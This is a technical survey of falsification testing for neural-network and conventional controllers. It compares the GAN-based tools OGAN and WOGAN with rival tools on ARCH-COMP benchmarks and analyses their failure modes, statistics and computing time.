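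The assumption is that every real image has a generated image within a distance of ε. This is useful for proving safety because the generated images then approximately cover the real ones. For falsification, however, every generated image that contributes to a violation should be close to a real one. The assumption does not ensure this, because it also allows the generator to produce any number of unrealistic images.

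Even a small difference between images may change the controller's output. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared a conditional GAN with a network that draws exactly one image for each state, using neural controllers on four simulated tasks. In a task where a car had to climb a hill, this network's pixel error was about 21 times lower than the GAN's, but the car's path still deviated from the true one by 3.05% of the state range, compared with 3.52% with the GAN. Training the network to reproduce the controller's actions as well as the pixels reduced the deviation to 0.07%. However, this fits the image model to one controller, so a tester may have to retrain it for another.

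### Latent numbers without a physical meaning

Geng and colleagues remove the latent numbers because nobody knows which conditions a given range of them represents, so a verifier may have to allow for many images that the camera would never produce. On all four tasks, their network matched the real camera more closely than the GAN did, with errors in the controller's actions 1.6 to 16.9 times lower. However, they treat the camera image as depending only on the state, so there was no change in lighting or weather for the GAN's latent numbers to represent. A model that produces one image per state cannot reveal a failure that occurs only in poor light.

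Akinwande and colleagues keep the variation but make each latent number stand for a physical quantity that describes the conditions under which an image was taken. They train a world model, a network that predicts what a system would observe, on simulated camera images paired with those conditions. For the greyscale braking task, their model scored 0.713 on structural similarity to unseen images, where 1 means identical, against 0.449 for the GAN of Cai and colleagues. It also had about one-fourteenth as many weights.

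Physical latents also make violations easier to check. If a collision occurs when a GAN's latent numbers are (0.003, −0.008, 0.001, 0.006), the tester has no way to recreate those conditions in the original driving simulator. With a latent number for lighting, the tester could set the same lighting in the simulator and run the test again. However, the model lets the latent numbers change independently at every step, 20 times a second. A proof of safety is stronger if it covers such rapid changes, but a violation that depends on them might never occur on a road.

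Akinwande and colleagues trained and tested their model only on simulated images, and their guarantees apply only to the system with the model in place of the camera. Much larger image models can also miss failures. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven world models as replacements for the surroundings of robots with learned controllers. It used pairs of scenes in which a small change, such as moving an object, lowered a robot's success rate in a conventional simulator. On one set of simulated two-armed tasks, 95.2% of the world models' responses understated the change in the success rate. A tester who relied on these models could easily conclude that a controller still works in scenes where it has begun to fail.

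## What has been measured, and on which controllers

Peltomäki and Porres have published detailed results for OGAN and WOGAN on one neural-network controller, which holds a magnet in the air. They also tried OGAN on a steam condenser with a neural-network controller, where it found no violation. Nearly all their other results come from conventional controllers.

### How to compare falsification tools

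A randomized search can succeed on one run and fail on the next, so experimenters repeat it and report the falsification rate, the share of searches that found a violation. Fewer repetitions give a less precise estimate of this rate. On the looser levitation requirement (β = 0.04), OGAN succeeded in 12 of 50 searches with a budget of 300 tests, for which Peltomäki and Porres give a 95% confidence interval of 14% to 38%. With a budget of 1,500 tests, it succeeded in 7 of 10 searches, with an interval of 42% to 93%.

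The intervals for perfect scores are too narrow. For ten successes out of ten, the method used to calculate intervals gives 100% to 100%, but a tool with a true success rate of 70% would still succeed ten times in a row about 3% of the time. An exact binomial interval extends down to 69% for ten out of ten and to 93% for 50 out of 50.

Tool comparisons usually also report the mean number of executions needed to find a violation. This mean includes only successful searches, so it can make a better result look worse. On the looser levitation requirement, OGAN's mean was 168.5 executions with the small budget and 607.7 with the large one, because the larger budget allowed late successes that would have counted as failures under the small one.

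The same problem affects comparisons between tools. On the requirement that forbids the car with the conventional automatic transmission from holding a speed between 50 and 60, random search succeeded in 12% of searches and OGAN in 48%. The successful searches took a mean of 68.2 executions with random search and 159.2 with OGAN. If each failed search is counted as the 300 executions it used, the means become about 272 for random search and 232 for OGAN.

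Peltomäki and Porres therefore borrow survival analysis from medical statistics, where researchers study how long patients live. Here, a search "survives" until it finds a violation. The survival curve S(t) is the probability that a search has found no violation after t tests. The Kaplan–Meier estimate of the curve is

S(t) = product over i from 1 to t of (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ),

where nᵢ is the number of searches still running just before test i and dᵢ is the number that find a violation with test i. Suppose that 5 of 50 searches succeed at test 10 and another 9 at test 20. The estimate after test 20 is (1 − 5/50)·(1 − 9/45) = 0.72, which is simply the 36 searches still running divided by 50. The curve ends at one minus the falsification rate, and a curve that falls faster means that the tool needs fewer tests.

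The log-rank test compares two such curves. Whenever a search succeeds, the test calculates how many successes each tool would be expected to have if the curves were the same, given how many of its searches were still running. It then adds up the differences between the actual and expected numbers. A large total gives a small p-value, which is evidence that the curves differ.

### Results on the levitation controller

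All the results below use references with three constant pieces:

| Method | Budget per search | Searches | Stricter requirement (β = 0.03) | Looser requirement (β = 0.04) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 300 | 50 | 86% | 0% |
| OGAN | 300 | 50 | 98% | 24% |
| OGAN | 1,500 | 10 | 100% | 70% |
| Tests from finished WOGAN generators | 1,500, after training | 50 | 100% | 2% |
| zlscheck, which can see inside the system | 300 | 50 | 100% | 100% |

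On the stricter requirement, the survival curves of OGAN and random search did not differ detectably (p = 0.608). The log-rank test may understate the difference, though, because both methods began with the same 75 random tests. Any search that succeeded in this phase did so at the same moment for both methods. These ties cannot reveal a difference, but the test counts them as independent evidence that the curves are alike. Fisher's exact test on the final counts alone, 49 successes against 43, gives a p-value of about 0.06. OGAN may well be somewhat better here, but random search succeeds so often that an improvement is hard to detect on this benchmark.

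The looser requirement gives much stronger evidence, because a gap of 12 successes to none would arise by chance only about twice in 10,000 experiments. OGAN's 50 searches used about 13,400 simulations, or roughly 1,120 per violation found. Random search found no violation in 15,000 simulations, or in another 75,000 in the WOGAN experiments, so it would probably need tens of thousands of simulations per violation.

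OGAN found a violation in 24% of searches with 300 tests and 70% of searches with 1,500. Five separate 300-test searches, each with a 24% chance of success, would find at least one violation about 75% of the time, and ten long searches are too few to distinguish 70% from 75%. A tester with 1,500 simulations might therefore do just as well by restarting OGAN every 300 tests, so the increase does not show that OGAN benefits from accumulating data over a long search.

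WOGAN's figures instead give the share of the 50 finished generators that produced at least one violation in a sample of 1,500 tests. Peltomäki and Porres do not report whether the training runs had already found a violation. The 2% therefore covers only the finished generators, and WOGAN may have found violations in a larger share of runs during training.

The tool zlscheck found violations of both requirements in every search, after an average of 1.3 executions for the stricter one and 1.1 for the looser one. Users must first rewrite the system in the programming language Zélus, so that zlscheck can access its internal workings during the simulation and lower the robustness by gradient descent. OGAN also follows a gradient, but it has to learn that gradient from the results of earlier tests.

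The looser requirement is therefore hard mainly for tools that have access only to inputs and outputs. A company that trained its own controller has the network's weights and could use them. But access to the system's internals does not guarantee success. On two requirements for the conventional transmission, zlscheck succeeded in 10% and 4% of searches, while OGAN succeeded in 100% and 96%.

### The rival tools

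Peltomäki and Porres compare OGAN with eleven tools from the 2021 and 2023 ARCH-COMP competitions. Besides zlscheck, these are:

- S-TaLiRo and its Python version Ψ-TaLiRo, collections of search methods that both used Bayesian optimisation here.
- ARIsTEO, which builds an approximate model of the system, lets S-TaLiRo search the model for violations and refines the model with the results.
- ATheNA, which searches by simulated annealing, helped by its users' hand-written hints.
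- Breach, which minimises robustness directly with general optimisation methods. One of these is CMA-ES, which draws tests from a normal distribution and moves the distribution towards the best ones.
- ForeSee, which builds on Breach and CMA-ES but computes robustness in a different way.
- FalStar, which divides the possible inputs into finer and finer parts and builds the signal during the run.
- falsify, which trains a reinforcement learning agent in advance to build a violating input piece by piece.
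- FalCAuN, which learns an automaton, a model with a limited number of states, and checks the automaton for violations.
- NNFal, the neural version of FlexiFal, which relies on a network trained in advance.

The number of executions is not a fair measure of effort for all the tools. ATheNA, falsify and NNFal use knowledge or training from before the search, which the reported counts leave out. FalStar, falsify and zlscheck can also react to the system during a run, which OGAN cannot. OGAN's learning rates were tuned on these same benchmarks.

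Most tools easily falsify the stricter levitation requirement. With up to 300 tests per search, ForeSee and ARIsTEO succeeded in every search, after 44.2 and 62.8 executions on average, compared with 76.0 for OGAN. FalStar succeeded in only 52% of searches, compared with 86% for random search. In 2023, with up to 1,500 tests per search, all five tools with published results succeeded in all ten searches. ForeSee needed 33.6 executions on average, ATheNA 35.8, ARIsTEO 83.7, OGAN 120.4 and Ψ-TaLiRo 155.5. OGAN's long random phase puts it at a disadvantage on a requirement this easy, because other tools can start improving their tests sooner.

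On the looser requirement, OGAN had the highest falsification rate in 2023, with seven successes out of ten, compared with five for ARIsTEO and one for ATheNA. The gap between OGAN and ARIsTEO could easily be due to chance, as Peltomäki and Porres acknowledge. ForeSee has no published result for this requirement in 2023, and its nine successes out of ten in 2026 used the freer input format. OGAN's mean of 607.7 executions is of the same order as the 534.0 that FReaK later needed with three constant pieces.

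### Results on the other benchmarks

The next table adds the remaining single requirements. "Best rival" is the highest rate any other tool reached in the 2023 competition, with ten searches of up to 1,500 tests. The WOGAN column is again based on 1,500 tests from each of 50 finished generators. A dash means Peltomäki and Porres give no figure.

| System and requirement | Controller | Random search, 300 tests | OGAN, 300 tests | OGAN, 1,500 tests | Best rival, 1,500 tests | WOGAN generators |
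|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam condenser | neural | – | – | no success | at most one tool succeeded | – |
| Transmission: speed below 120 for 20 s | conventional | 0% | 82% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Transmission: speed not held between 50 and 60 | conventional | 12% | 48% | – | – | – |
| Transmission: below 35 for 4 s at low engine speed | conventional | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Transmission: below 50 for 8 s at low engine speed | conventional | 16% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
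| Transmission: below 65 for 20 s at low engine speed | conventional | 28% | 96% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Transmission: below 80 for 30 s, engine under 4,500 rpm | conventional | 86% | 88% | – | – | – |
| Transmission: below 50 for 30 s, engine under 2,700 rpm | conventional | 4% | 92% | – | – | – |
| Fuel control | conventional | 42% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 42% |
| Chasing cars, easier requirement | conventional | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
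| Chasing cars, hardest requirement | conventional | 0% | 0% | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| F-16 ground collision avoidance | conventional | 0% | 36% | 70% | 100% | 0% |
| Pacemaker | conventional | 32% | 92% | 100% | 100% | – |

OGAN did much better than random search on most of the conventional systems. The difference was not significant on the easier chasing-cars requirement (log-rank test, p = 0.736) or the transmission requirement with the 4,500 rpm limit (p = 0.869).

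OGAN's results against other tools are more mixed. On the transmission requirement about speeds between 50 and 60, Breach and FalStar succeeded in every search of up to 300 tests, whereas OGAN failed in more than half. On fuel control, OGAN succeeded every time but needed 76.8 executions on average, while ARIsTEO, ForeSee and Breach needed 3.0 or fewer, so OGAN's 75 random tests were largely unnecessary. ForeSee was the only tool to violate the hardest chasing-cars requirement reliably.

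For the F-16, OGAN had the best falsification rate among the tools with a budget of 300 tests, ahead of S-TaLiRo with 14%. When the budget was 1,500 tests, ATheNA did better than OGAN, reaching 100% with a mean of 151.1 executions against OGAN's 612.1. It is unclear how much of this lead came from ATheNA's hand-written hints.

Peltomäki and Porres conclude that OGAN has "state-of-the-art" effectiveness and efficiency. They point out that no tool in the comparison was best everywhere, and the table supports this for conventional controllers. But the results also depend on the choice of benchmarks. Peltomäki and Porres left out requirements that random search could usually violate within 75 tests, and those that at most one competing tool could violate. Leaving out the hard requirements removed a second fuel-control requirement and the steam condenser, one of the competition's two benchmarks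 with neural-network controllers, from their results tables. They state that OGAN could violate neither. By their 75-test rule, they should probably also have dropped the easier chasing-cars requirement, which random search violated after 23.5 tests on average.

WOGAN's strength is the number of different violations it finds rather than its falsification rate. On the transmission requirement with the four-second limit, a sample of 1,500 WOGAN tests contained 451.4 groups of distinct violations on average, compared with 4.2 for random tests. For the other two limits at low engine speed, the averages were 135.1 against 1.2 and 149.3 against 2.2. On fuel control, however, 90% of random samples of this size included a violation, compared with 42% of WOGAN's.

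### Computing time

A tool that needs fewer simulations can still take longer, because training its neural networks takes time. Peltomäki and Porres timed the searches on a desktop computer with a ten-core processor and a high-end graphics card. A search on the looser levitation requirement took 848 seconds on average with OGAN and 320 seconds with random search. OGAN's 50 searches found 12 violations, or one for about every 59 minutes of total search time.

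On the stricter requirement, OGAN took 188 seconds and random search 122. When failed searches count as 300 tests, OGAN used about 80 tests per search and random search about 116. OGAN thus saved some 35 simulations but spent about 73 seconds on its networks. The two methods would take equal time if each simulation took a little over two seconds instead of roughly one. This estimate is rough because the difference in test numbers could partly be chance.

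The share of search time spent on training varies widely between systems. An F-16 simulation takes less than a tenth of a second, so OGAN spent 93% of its time on training and needed 334 seconds per search, against 25 for random search. On fuel control, OGAN was faster, at 193 seconds against 445, because it usually found a violation before it had trained its networks more than a few times.

WOGAN spends far less time on training than OGAN because it keeps its networks between rounds instead of starting again. A WOGAN levitation run with 1,500 tests took about 1,525 seconds, or about one second per test, while OGAN took about 3.2 seconds per test on the looser requirement.

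### Contests on road and drone testing

Peltomäki and Porres report that WOGAN was among the top tools in the 2022 and 2023 road contests and came first in the 2024 drone contest. These contests were part of an annual workshop on search-based software testing. In the drone contest, a failure could be a collision with an obstacle.

In the 2023 contest, a road counted as a failure if more than 95% of the car was outside its lane at any time. Roads had to fit on a map of 200 by 200 units and could not cross themselves or have overly sharp bends. One simulation typically takes 30 to 40 seconds, so the contest resembles the situation the method was designed for.

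The contests judged the tests that WOGAN ran while it was still training, so, unlike the falsification rates of its finished generators, they provide evidence about WOGAN as a search tool. But the road contests tested the driving program that comes with the simulator, and Peltomäki and Porres do not mention a neural network in the drone's controller. The rankings are therefore at most indirect evidence about neural-network controllers.

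Peltomäki and Porres stress that WOGAN used no domain knowledge in the contests, which is true of the training but not of how they described roads. They described each road with five numbers for how sharply it bends along its length. Choosing these numbers at random gives a valid road much more often than choosing random points on the map would.

Later experiments outside the contest used the same simulator, with 300 simulations to train each generator. When nine numbers described a road, 300 tests from a trained generator contained 14.3 groups of distinct failures on average, compared with 7.0 for random roads. Both methods found at least one failure in all 20 samples. The simplified car model from the AmbieGen tool, which treats the car as a point, was harder to make fail. With five numbers per road, 88% of WOGAN's samples included a failure, compared with 22% of random samples.

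WOGAN took longer than random search to find valid roads. When each road was described by nine numbers, WOGAN needed about 9 seconds to produce each new test during training, although training the networks took less than 0.02 seconds. The simulation took about 32 seconds.

### Who ran the tests

Most of the published measurements of OGAN and WOGAN come from the group that developed them. The contests are partly an exception, since other researchers set the rules. Peltomäki, from the group, co-wrote the report on the 2023 road contest with three others, but nobody from the group co-wrote the reports on the 2022 and 2024 contests.

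ARCH-COMP offers a more limited check. Khandait and colleagues explain in the 2024 report that two of them lead the validation and the others represent the participants, who contribute their own results. The validation covers the submitted tests but does not repeat the search, so it cannot confirm how often a tool succeeds or how many tests it needs.

The comparison with the 2021 tools has a similar limitation. Peltomäki and Porres ran OGAN themselves and copied the other tools' results from earlier publications. Those publications did not include the data needed for survival curves, so the comparison relies on falsification rates and means.

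More recent studies rarely include either algorithm. Kundu and colleagues compared their tool FlexiFal with the participants in the 2024 competition, by which time the Åbo group had replaced OGAN with EXAMNET. Falsification rates were nearly the same across the tools. FReaK needed very few simulations but could not falsify the F-16 requirement or the harder fuel-control requirement, while the decision-tree version of FlexiFal falsified both.

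Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues tested LLM-Falsifier, which uses a language model to propose tests, on the levitation controller and the steam condenser. They compared it with random search and the best tools of the 2025 competition. No GAN-based tool took part in that competition. Tsujio and colleagues report that RampoNN speeds up the search for violations in their two conventional control programs by up to 98.27%.

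### Other neural-network controllers that could serve as tests

ARCH-COMP's category for formal verification has a larger collection of neural-network controllers. *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (2024), which covers AI and neural-network control systems, describes better verification results than in the previous year and speed-ups of up to a factor of ten. For example, the verification tools JuliaReach and NNV became faster on a benchmark called TORA, which comes with several neural-network controllers. OGAN would be a useful complement where a verifier's result is inconclusive, since a requirement that has been proved has no violations to find. Peltomäki and Porres used none of these systems in their OGAN and WOGAN experiments.

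Engineers can also choose from the 62 controller models that Yusuf and Gaaloul (2026) collected from research repositories, MathWorks examples and verification competitions for *An Empirical Study of Architectural Shift from Traditional to AI-Enabled Simulink Controllers*. Of the 31 they classify as AI-enabled, 23 use deep reinforcement learning, three use other deep neural networks and five use fuzzy logic, which applies graded rules instead of a neural network. The 23 reinforcement learning models share the same basic structure, so the collection is less varied than these numbers suggest.

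Neural controllers are not always easy to recognise. Yusuf and Gaaloul showed 12 of the models to 13 people with experience in controller design. The steam condenser's controller has its neural layers among conventional control blocks, so only five of the 13 people recognised it as AI-enabled.

The study also gives a reason for caution about applying results from conventional controllers to neural ones. Eight of the 11 PID controllers, the most common conventional type, contained blocks such as limits on a command's size or rate of change, but none of the 23 reinforcement learning controllers did. According to Yusuf and Gaaloul, developers of AI-enabled controllers tend to handle such limits during training, for example by penalising overly large commands. A learned limit may fail on inputs that the training did not cover, so the two kinds of controller may break the same requirement in different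 ways.

Their collection includes a fuel-control model with a reinforcement learning controller. With a conventional controller, OGAN found a violation of the fuel-control requirement in every search. Running OGAN on a conventional and a learned controller for the same engine, with the same requirement and budget, would directly measure how much the type of controller affects the results.

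## How the method fails, and what has been tried against it

Random search beat WOGAN on the fuel-control benchmark (AFC27 in the competition), which has a conventional controller. Peltomäki and Porres drew a sample of 1,500 tests from each of 50 finished WOGAN generators. Of these samples, 42% contained at least one violation, compared with 90% of random samples of the same size. They reported this failure and most of the others below in their own papers. Nearly all of these failures involve conventional controllers.

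### A filter that throws violations away

To find the cause, Peltomäki and Porres drew new samples from the same generators without using the analyzer to select tests. This time 96% of the samples contained a violation. The generators had learned to produce violations, but the selection step was removing them.

WOGAN generates candidates until the lowest prediction so far is at or below a rising threshold, then runs that candidate. Suppose the analyzer predicts 0.02 for a violating test. The threshold is 0.05 after one candidate, so WOGAN runs the test as soon as the generator produces it. If the analyzer predicts 0.3 instead, the threshold takes seven candidates to get that high, and WOGAN runs the violating test only if the other six all have higher predictions. If half of all candidates have predictions below 0.3, the chance of this is 1 in 64. Seven candidates also give seven chances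 of producing such a test, but WOGAN would still run it only about a ninth as often as without selection. (The predictions are invented.)

Peltomäki and Porres blame an analyzer that is not accurate enough when the true robustness is close to 0. They measured the effect of removing the analyzer but did not report the analyzer's errors near 0, so this cause is an inference.

The form of the requirement may explain why the predictions go wrong. The requirement applies only after a sudden throttle change, from below 8.8 to above 40 or the reverse. A measured deviation must stay below 0.008 from one to five time units after the change. If the throttle jumps from 10 to 50, the requirement narrowly fails to apply, and the scaled robustness is at most (10 − 8.8)/52.4, or about 0.02. If the throttle jumps from 8 to 50 and the deviation peaks at 0.004, the requirement applies and holds with a scaled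 robustness of 0.5.

Tests just short of the trigger therefore look like near misses, and most tests beyond it look safe, although only tests beyond it can violate the requirement. An analyzer that has learned this pattern predicts high robustness in the region that contains the violations. WOGAN's results fit this explanation, since selection lowered the upper quantile of robustness from 0.485 to 0.164, an apparent improvement, but also removed violations.

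WOGAN's samples contained 2.2 groups of distinct violations on average, but 58% of the samples had none. The rest averaged about 5.2, compared with 3.0 for the random samples that contained a violation, so selection probably worked well for some generators and badly for others. OGAN uses the same selection rule and violated this requirement in every search, so the rule is not always harmful.

A tester can detect the problem by running some of the generator's tests without selection, or by counting how many selected tests trigger the requirement at all. Dropping selection everywhere would be a poor remedy, because selection removed many safe tests on the conventional transmission. A simple compromise is to run half the tests without selection. If 1,500 unselected tests contain a violation 96% of the time, 750 should contain one at least 80% of the time, and the tester can still use the analyzer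 for the other 750.

Sharp changes in robustness also occur in road testing. Peltomäki and colleagues show two roads that look almost the same, but the simulated car was at most 26% outside its lane on one and at most 99% on the other. A network with few training examples nearby would probably predict similar values for both.

### Robustness that hardly varies

Neither OGAN nor WOGAN has found a test that violates CC4, the hardest requirement for the chasing cars, which use a conventional driving algorithm. CC4 requires that every moment up to time 65 be followed, within 30 time units, by a stretch of 20 time units in which the gap between the last two cars stays at 8 or more. Peltomäki and Porres observed a maximum scaled robustness of only 0.008 in 10,000 random tests.

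Much of this flatness comes from the scaling. The tester states a range for each car's position, from −220 to 30 for one car and from −210 to 40 for the other. The software treats the two ranges as independent, so it allows for a gap of up to 260, and the scaled robustness is (gap − 8)/252. A value of 0.008 corresponds to a gap of about 10. The middle half of the random tests scored about 0.007, a gap of roughly 9.6 to 9.9. A violation needs a gap below 8, and the difference between that and these tests' gaps is less than 0.01 on the networks' scale.

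As a result, the generator gets little guidance from the discriminator's slope, because a discriminator that outputs 0.007 for every test has almost no error left to reduce. The selection rule also stops working because the threshold is 0.05 after the first candidate. If the predictions are on the right scale, OGAN and WOGAN accept the first candidate every time. Even a perfect analyzer would make no difference, and it made none in the WOGAN experiments.

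This may also explain why Peltomäki and Porres found that selection did not improve WOGAN's rank on either chasing-cars requirement or on the F-16. They write that they do not know the reason. On the chasing cars, nearly all tests are below the first threshold of 0.05. On the F-16, most are below the second threshold of about 0.10, so WOGAN rarely compares more than two candidates.

A histogram of the initial random tests would show the problem before any training. One remedy could be to treat the gap as a single signal with its own range. With a range from 0 to 20, gaps of 9.6 to 9.9 would score about 0.13 to 0.16 instead of 0.007. Another could be to generate a fixed number of candidates and run the one with the lowest prediction, whatever the scale. Peltomäki and Porres did not test either remedy, and neither would help if the inputs hardly affect the gap.

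WOGAN's adaptive bins were meant for such narrow ranges, but its tests for this requirement were hardly closer to a violation than random ones. ForeSee, which computes robustness differently, found a violation in nine of ten attempts. This suggests that a different robustness measure can help, but ForeSee also uses a different search method, so the measure may not be the reason it did better.

### Robustness that changes in steps

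Peltomäki and Porres left the pacemaker, which has a simple conventional controller, out of the WOGAN study because its robustness takes few values. The pacemaker must deliver between 8 and 15 paces in 10 seconds. If it delivers n paces, the robustness is the smaller of 15 − n and n − 8, so the only positive values are 1, 2 and 3. The system also rounds each input to the nearest whole number, so small changes to a test often have no effect.

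WOGAN is expected to fail on the pacemaker for two reasons, both conjectures because no WOGAN experiment was run on it. If every test selected for training has the same robustness, the generator may learn to produce only tests with that robustness. The analyzer may also fail to generalise when most of its examples have the same value, so WOGAN would probably not run a better test even if the generator produced one.

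Despite the same steps, OGAN found a violation in 92% of searches with a budget of 300 tests, compared with 32% for random search. One likely reason is that its discriminator is a continuous function. Its output must fall gradually between a group of tests with robustness 2 and a group with robustness 1, so it can provide a slope where the true robustness is flat.

A tester can count the distinct values the measure takes in the initial random tests and, if there are few, look for a more gradual measure. For the upper limit of 15 paces in 10 seconds, this could be the time between the end of the 10 seconds and when the sixteenth pace would arrive. That time shrinks gradually as the pacemaker approaches a violation, while the count stays at 15.

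### Generators that repeat themselves

Peltomäki and Porres deliberately overfit OGAN's generator in each round, so its tests are similar to each other, although they do not report how similar. The more similar the candidate tests are, the less it helps to generate ten and choose the best instead of running the first.

OGAN starts each round with new networks, so the next generator may concentrate on another region. Restarting this way is enough to find one violation, but not to collect different ones. With WOGAN, Peltomäki and colleagues typically found clusters of failing roads that differed greatly from each other, although the failures from random search were even more varied.

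A high failure rate can hide this problem. Delecki and colleagues tested adaptive stress testing, which trains an agent to cause failures, on an F-16 with a conventional controller. The failure rate averaged 41% over five training runs, with a standard deviation of 49 percentage points, as one would expect if two agents caused failures almost every time and the other three almost never did. The method's coverage of the known failures was only 0.002.

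Delecki and colleagues, who do not belong to the Åbo group, remark that OGAN targets single kinds of failure. They did not run OGAN, so the remark concerns its design. WOGAN, the main remedy within the GAN family, can still fill its training data with near-copies. Grouping the violating tests by similarity during the search would reveal these near-copies. The tester could then limit how many tests from one group enter a training batch, although Peltomäki and Porres did not try this.

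### Searches that get stuck

Peltomäki and Porres warn that both algorithms can get stuck in local minima, but they do not show that this happened in any particular search. On the looser requirement for the levitation system, which has a neural-network controller, OGAN failed in 38 of 50 searches. Local minima could explain some of these failures, but so could poor predictions or too small a budget.

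WOGAN most clearly stops short of a violation on the conventional transmission, where the car must stay below a speed of 120 for 20 seconds. Based on the quantile scores, converted back to speeds, a quarter of the random tests reached a top speed of about 88 or more. With WOGAN, three quarters reached at least 104 and a quarter reached at least 108. Yet none of the 75,000 tests from the 50 generators violated the requirement, whereas OGAN found a violation in 82% of its 300-test searches.

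The difference probably lies in how the generators learn. WOGAN's generator imitates tests that WOGAN has already run, so its training objective does not directly reward exceeding the speeds in those tests. OGAN's generator follows the slope of the predictions and can continue beyond the fastest test so far. If this is right, WOGAN's generator is not in a local minimum of robustness, since more throttle would still lower the robustness.

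WOGAN guards against getting stuck mainly by running more random tests during the search, which OGAN can also do. Peltomäki and Porres ran WOGAN on the road benchmarks with no random tests after the initial phase, but they did not compare WOGAN with and without these later tests on the same benchmark, so the benefit of the later tests is unmeasured. In the OGAN paper, they suggest that a multi-armed bandit could decide when to run a random test, but they have not explored this.

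A tester could also combine the two algorithms, for example by adding a violation found by OGAN to WOGAN's training data. For the speed limit, this would give WOGAN's generator an example above 120 to train on, but a single example might also cause it to produce near-copies. The group's software can already run several search algorithms on one task.

A stall is easy to miss because, with a safe system too, the lowest robustness stops falling and the budget runs out. In 2022, Peltomäki and colleagues suggested that failure to find a violation could be taken as a sign that no faults exist, provided that the robustness is well behaved and the random tests are representative. Later results are a reason not to rely on this, since WOGAN's generators never found a violation of the speed limit of 120 or the hardest chasing-cars requirement, although other tools found violations of both.

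### The unexplained cluster near 0.9

WOGAN's generators produce a cluster of tests with robustness near 0.9 on the transmission requirement that limits the speed to 35 for 4 seconds at low engine speed. Peltomäki and Porres do not know why, but they suspect that the safer tests in the training data are the cause.

This is plausible early in the search, when half of the stored tests are eligible for training, but less so at the end, when only the 10% with the lowest robustness are eligible. By then the collection contains 1,500 tests, about three quarters of which the generator produced and the analyzer selected. The 150 eligible tests are unlikely to include any near 0.9. But the networks keep their weights from round to round, so the generator may retain some of what it learned from earlier data.

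The other explanation, given earlier, is that a little too much throttle pushes the engine past 3,000 rpm, where the requirement no longer applies. The recordings include engine speed, so the two explanations are easy to tell apart. If nearly all the tests in the cluster exceed 3,000 rpm, the requirement's condition is the likely cause. But Peltomäki and Porres refer to similar patterns on other benchmarks, and the condition could not explain a cluster on a system that has no such condition.

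Selecting tests with the analyzer removes most of the cluster. Selection had the same effect on random tests, so the effect does not depend on the generator. But selection does not address the cause of the clustering, and the tester has to trust the same kind of filter that discarded violations on the fuel-control system.

### Tests that are not valid

Any vector within the ranges is a valid test for the levitation controller. Valid roads are harder to generate, because they must fit on the map, must not cross themselves and must not bend too sharply. Peltomäki and colleagues estimated that six points chosen at random on the map form a valid road 0.36% of the time, so random selection would need about 280 attempts for each valid road.

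They therefore describe a road by how sharply it bends:

1. Start at the middle of the bottom edge of the map, facing up.
2. Take the first number, a curvature between −0.07 and 0.07, and follow a curve with that curvature for 15 units. At most, this turns the road by about 60 degrees.
3. Mark a point at the end of the curve and continue from there with the next number.
4. Give all the points to the simulator, which draws a smooth road through them.

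With five numbers, 48% of random roads are valid. Fixing the start excludes no important roads, because moving or rotating a road should not change how the car drives. The encoding does exclude complicated roads, and Peltomäki and Porres later used seven and nine numbers to allow more of them. Generation then took longer:

| Numbers per road | Random search, seconds per valid test | WOGAN in training, seconds per valid test | Simulation, seconds |
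|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 | 2.7 | 28 |
| 7 | 1.0 | 5.9 | 29 |
| 9 | 1.0 | 9.0 | 32 |

Peltomäki and Porres attribute the long times to invalid candidates. WOGAN must find several valid roads to compare, whereas random search needs only one. Roads that cause failures probably also bend more sharply, which brings them closer to being invalid. WOGAN does not store the rejected roads, so its networks never train on examples of invalid roads.

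The longer encoding may still be worth the extra time. With nine numbers, 300 tests from a finished generator took about 3.3 hours and contained 14.3 groups of distinct failures, or roughly 4.4 groups per hour. With five numbers, they took about 2.2 hours and contained 7.7 groups, or roughly 3.5 per hour. The comparison is rough because similarity is on a different scale in each encoding, and the simulator sometimes slowed down for unknown reasons.

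Peltomäki and Porres leave better generation of valid tests to future research. One option is to train a small network to predict whether a test is valid. The checking software can label thousands of roads without running any simulations, so training data would be plentiful.

Testers of image classifiers have tried adjusting the generator's random input instead. Merabishvili and colleagues move it towards the average only as far as needed to produce an acceptable image, rather than by a fixed amount. For handwritten digits, human reviewers judged 60% of the tests valid, compared with 44% without adjustment, and the diversity measure rose from 0.194 to 0.252. A fixed adjustment had achieved 80% validity but less diversity. On small colour photographs, the adaptive method improved neither validity nor diversity. This result has no direct equivalent for road generators, because a road's validity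 is determined by fixed rules rather than human judgement.

### Diffusion models as a replacement

In June 2024, Delecki and colleagues published DiFS, a closely related method that uses a diffusion model, and cited an earlier version of the OGAN paper. In the March 2025 version of the OGAN paper, Peltomäki and Porres wrote that they knew of no attempt to use diffusion models for falsification. DiFS does not take STL formulas, but it defines failure in essentially the same way. For example, one of its test systems is a pendulum with a conventional controller, which fails if the pendulum tilts more than 30 degrees from vertical. The equivalent STL requirement is "always, angle ≤ 30".

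DiFS has no analyzer and simulates every disturbance it generates, so it can't discard a violation because of a wrong prediction. But it needs far more simulations, 50,000 to 100,000. A single round takes 10,000, more than six times WOGAN's whole budget. DiFS also trains more slowly than simple statistical methods. On the F-16, it took 7.6 hours, while the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly fits normal distributions to the best tests so far, took 0.7 hours.

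The best evidence for diffusion models is the variety of failures they find. DiFS found both ways the pendulum can fall, left and right, while the cross-entropy method and adaptive stress testing each had coverage below 0.5 on that problem. On the simulated moon lander, the cross-entropy method found no failures.

Wang and colleagues tested a similar model on a simulated car with a fixed, conventional driving policy. The car crosses an intersection while another car approaches from one of four directions, and the model generates errors in the first car's measurements of the other. They trained a separate model for each direction:

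| Direction of the other car | Collisions with random errors | Collisions with the diffusion model | Collisions with the cross-entropy method | Coverage, diffusion model | Coverage, cross-entropy method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South | 1 in 690,000 | 21.3% | 0% | 0.80 | – |
| North | 1 in 1,300 | 0.5% | 1.3% | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| West | 1 in 46,000 | 0.9% | 0.7% | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| East | 1 in 11,000 | 1.6% | 1.4% | 0.78 | 0.38 |

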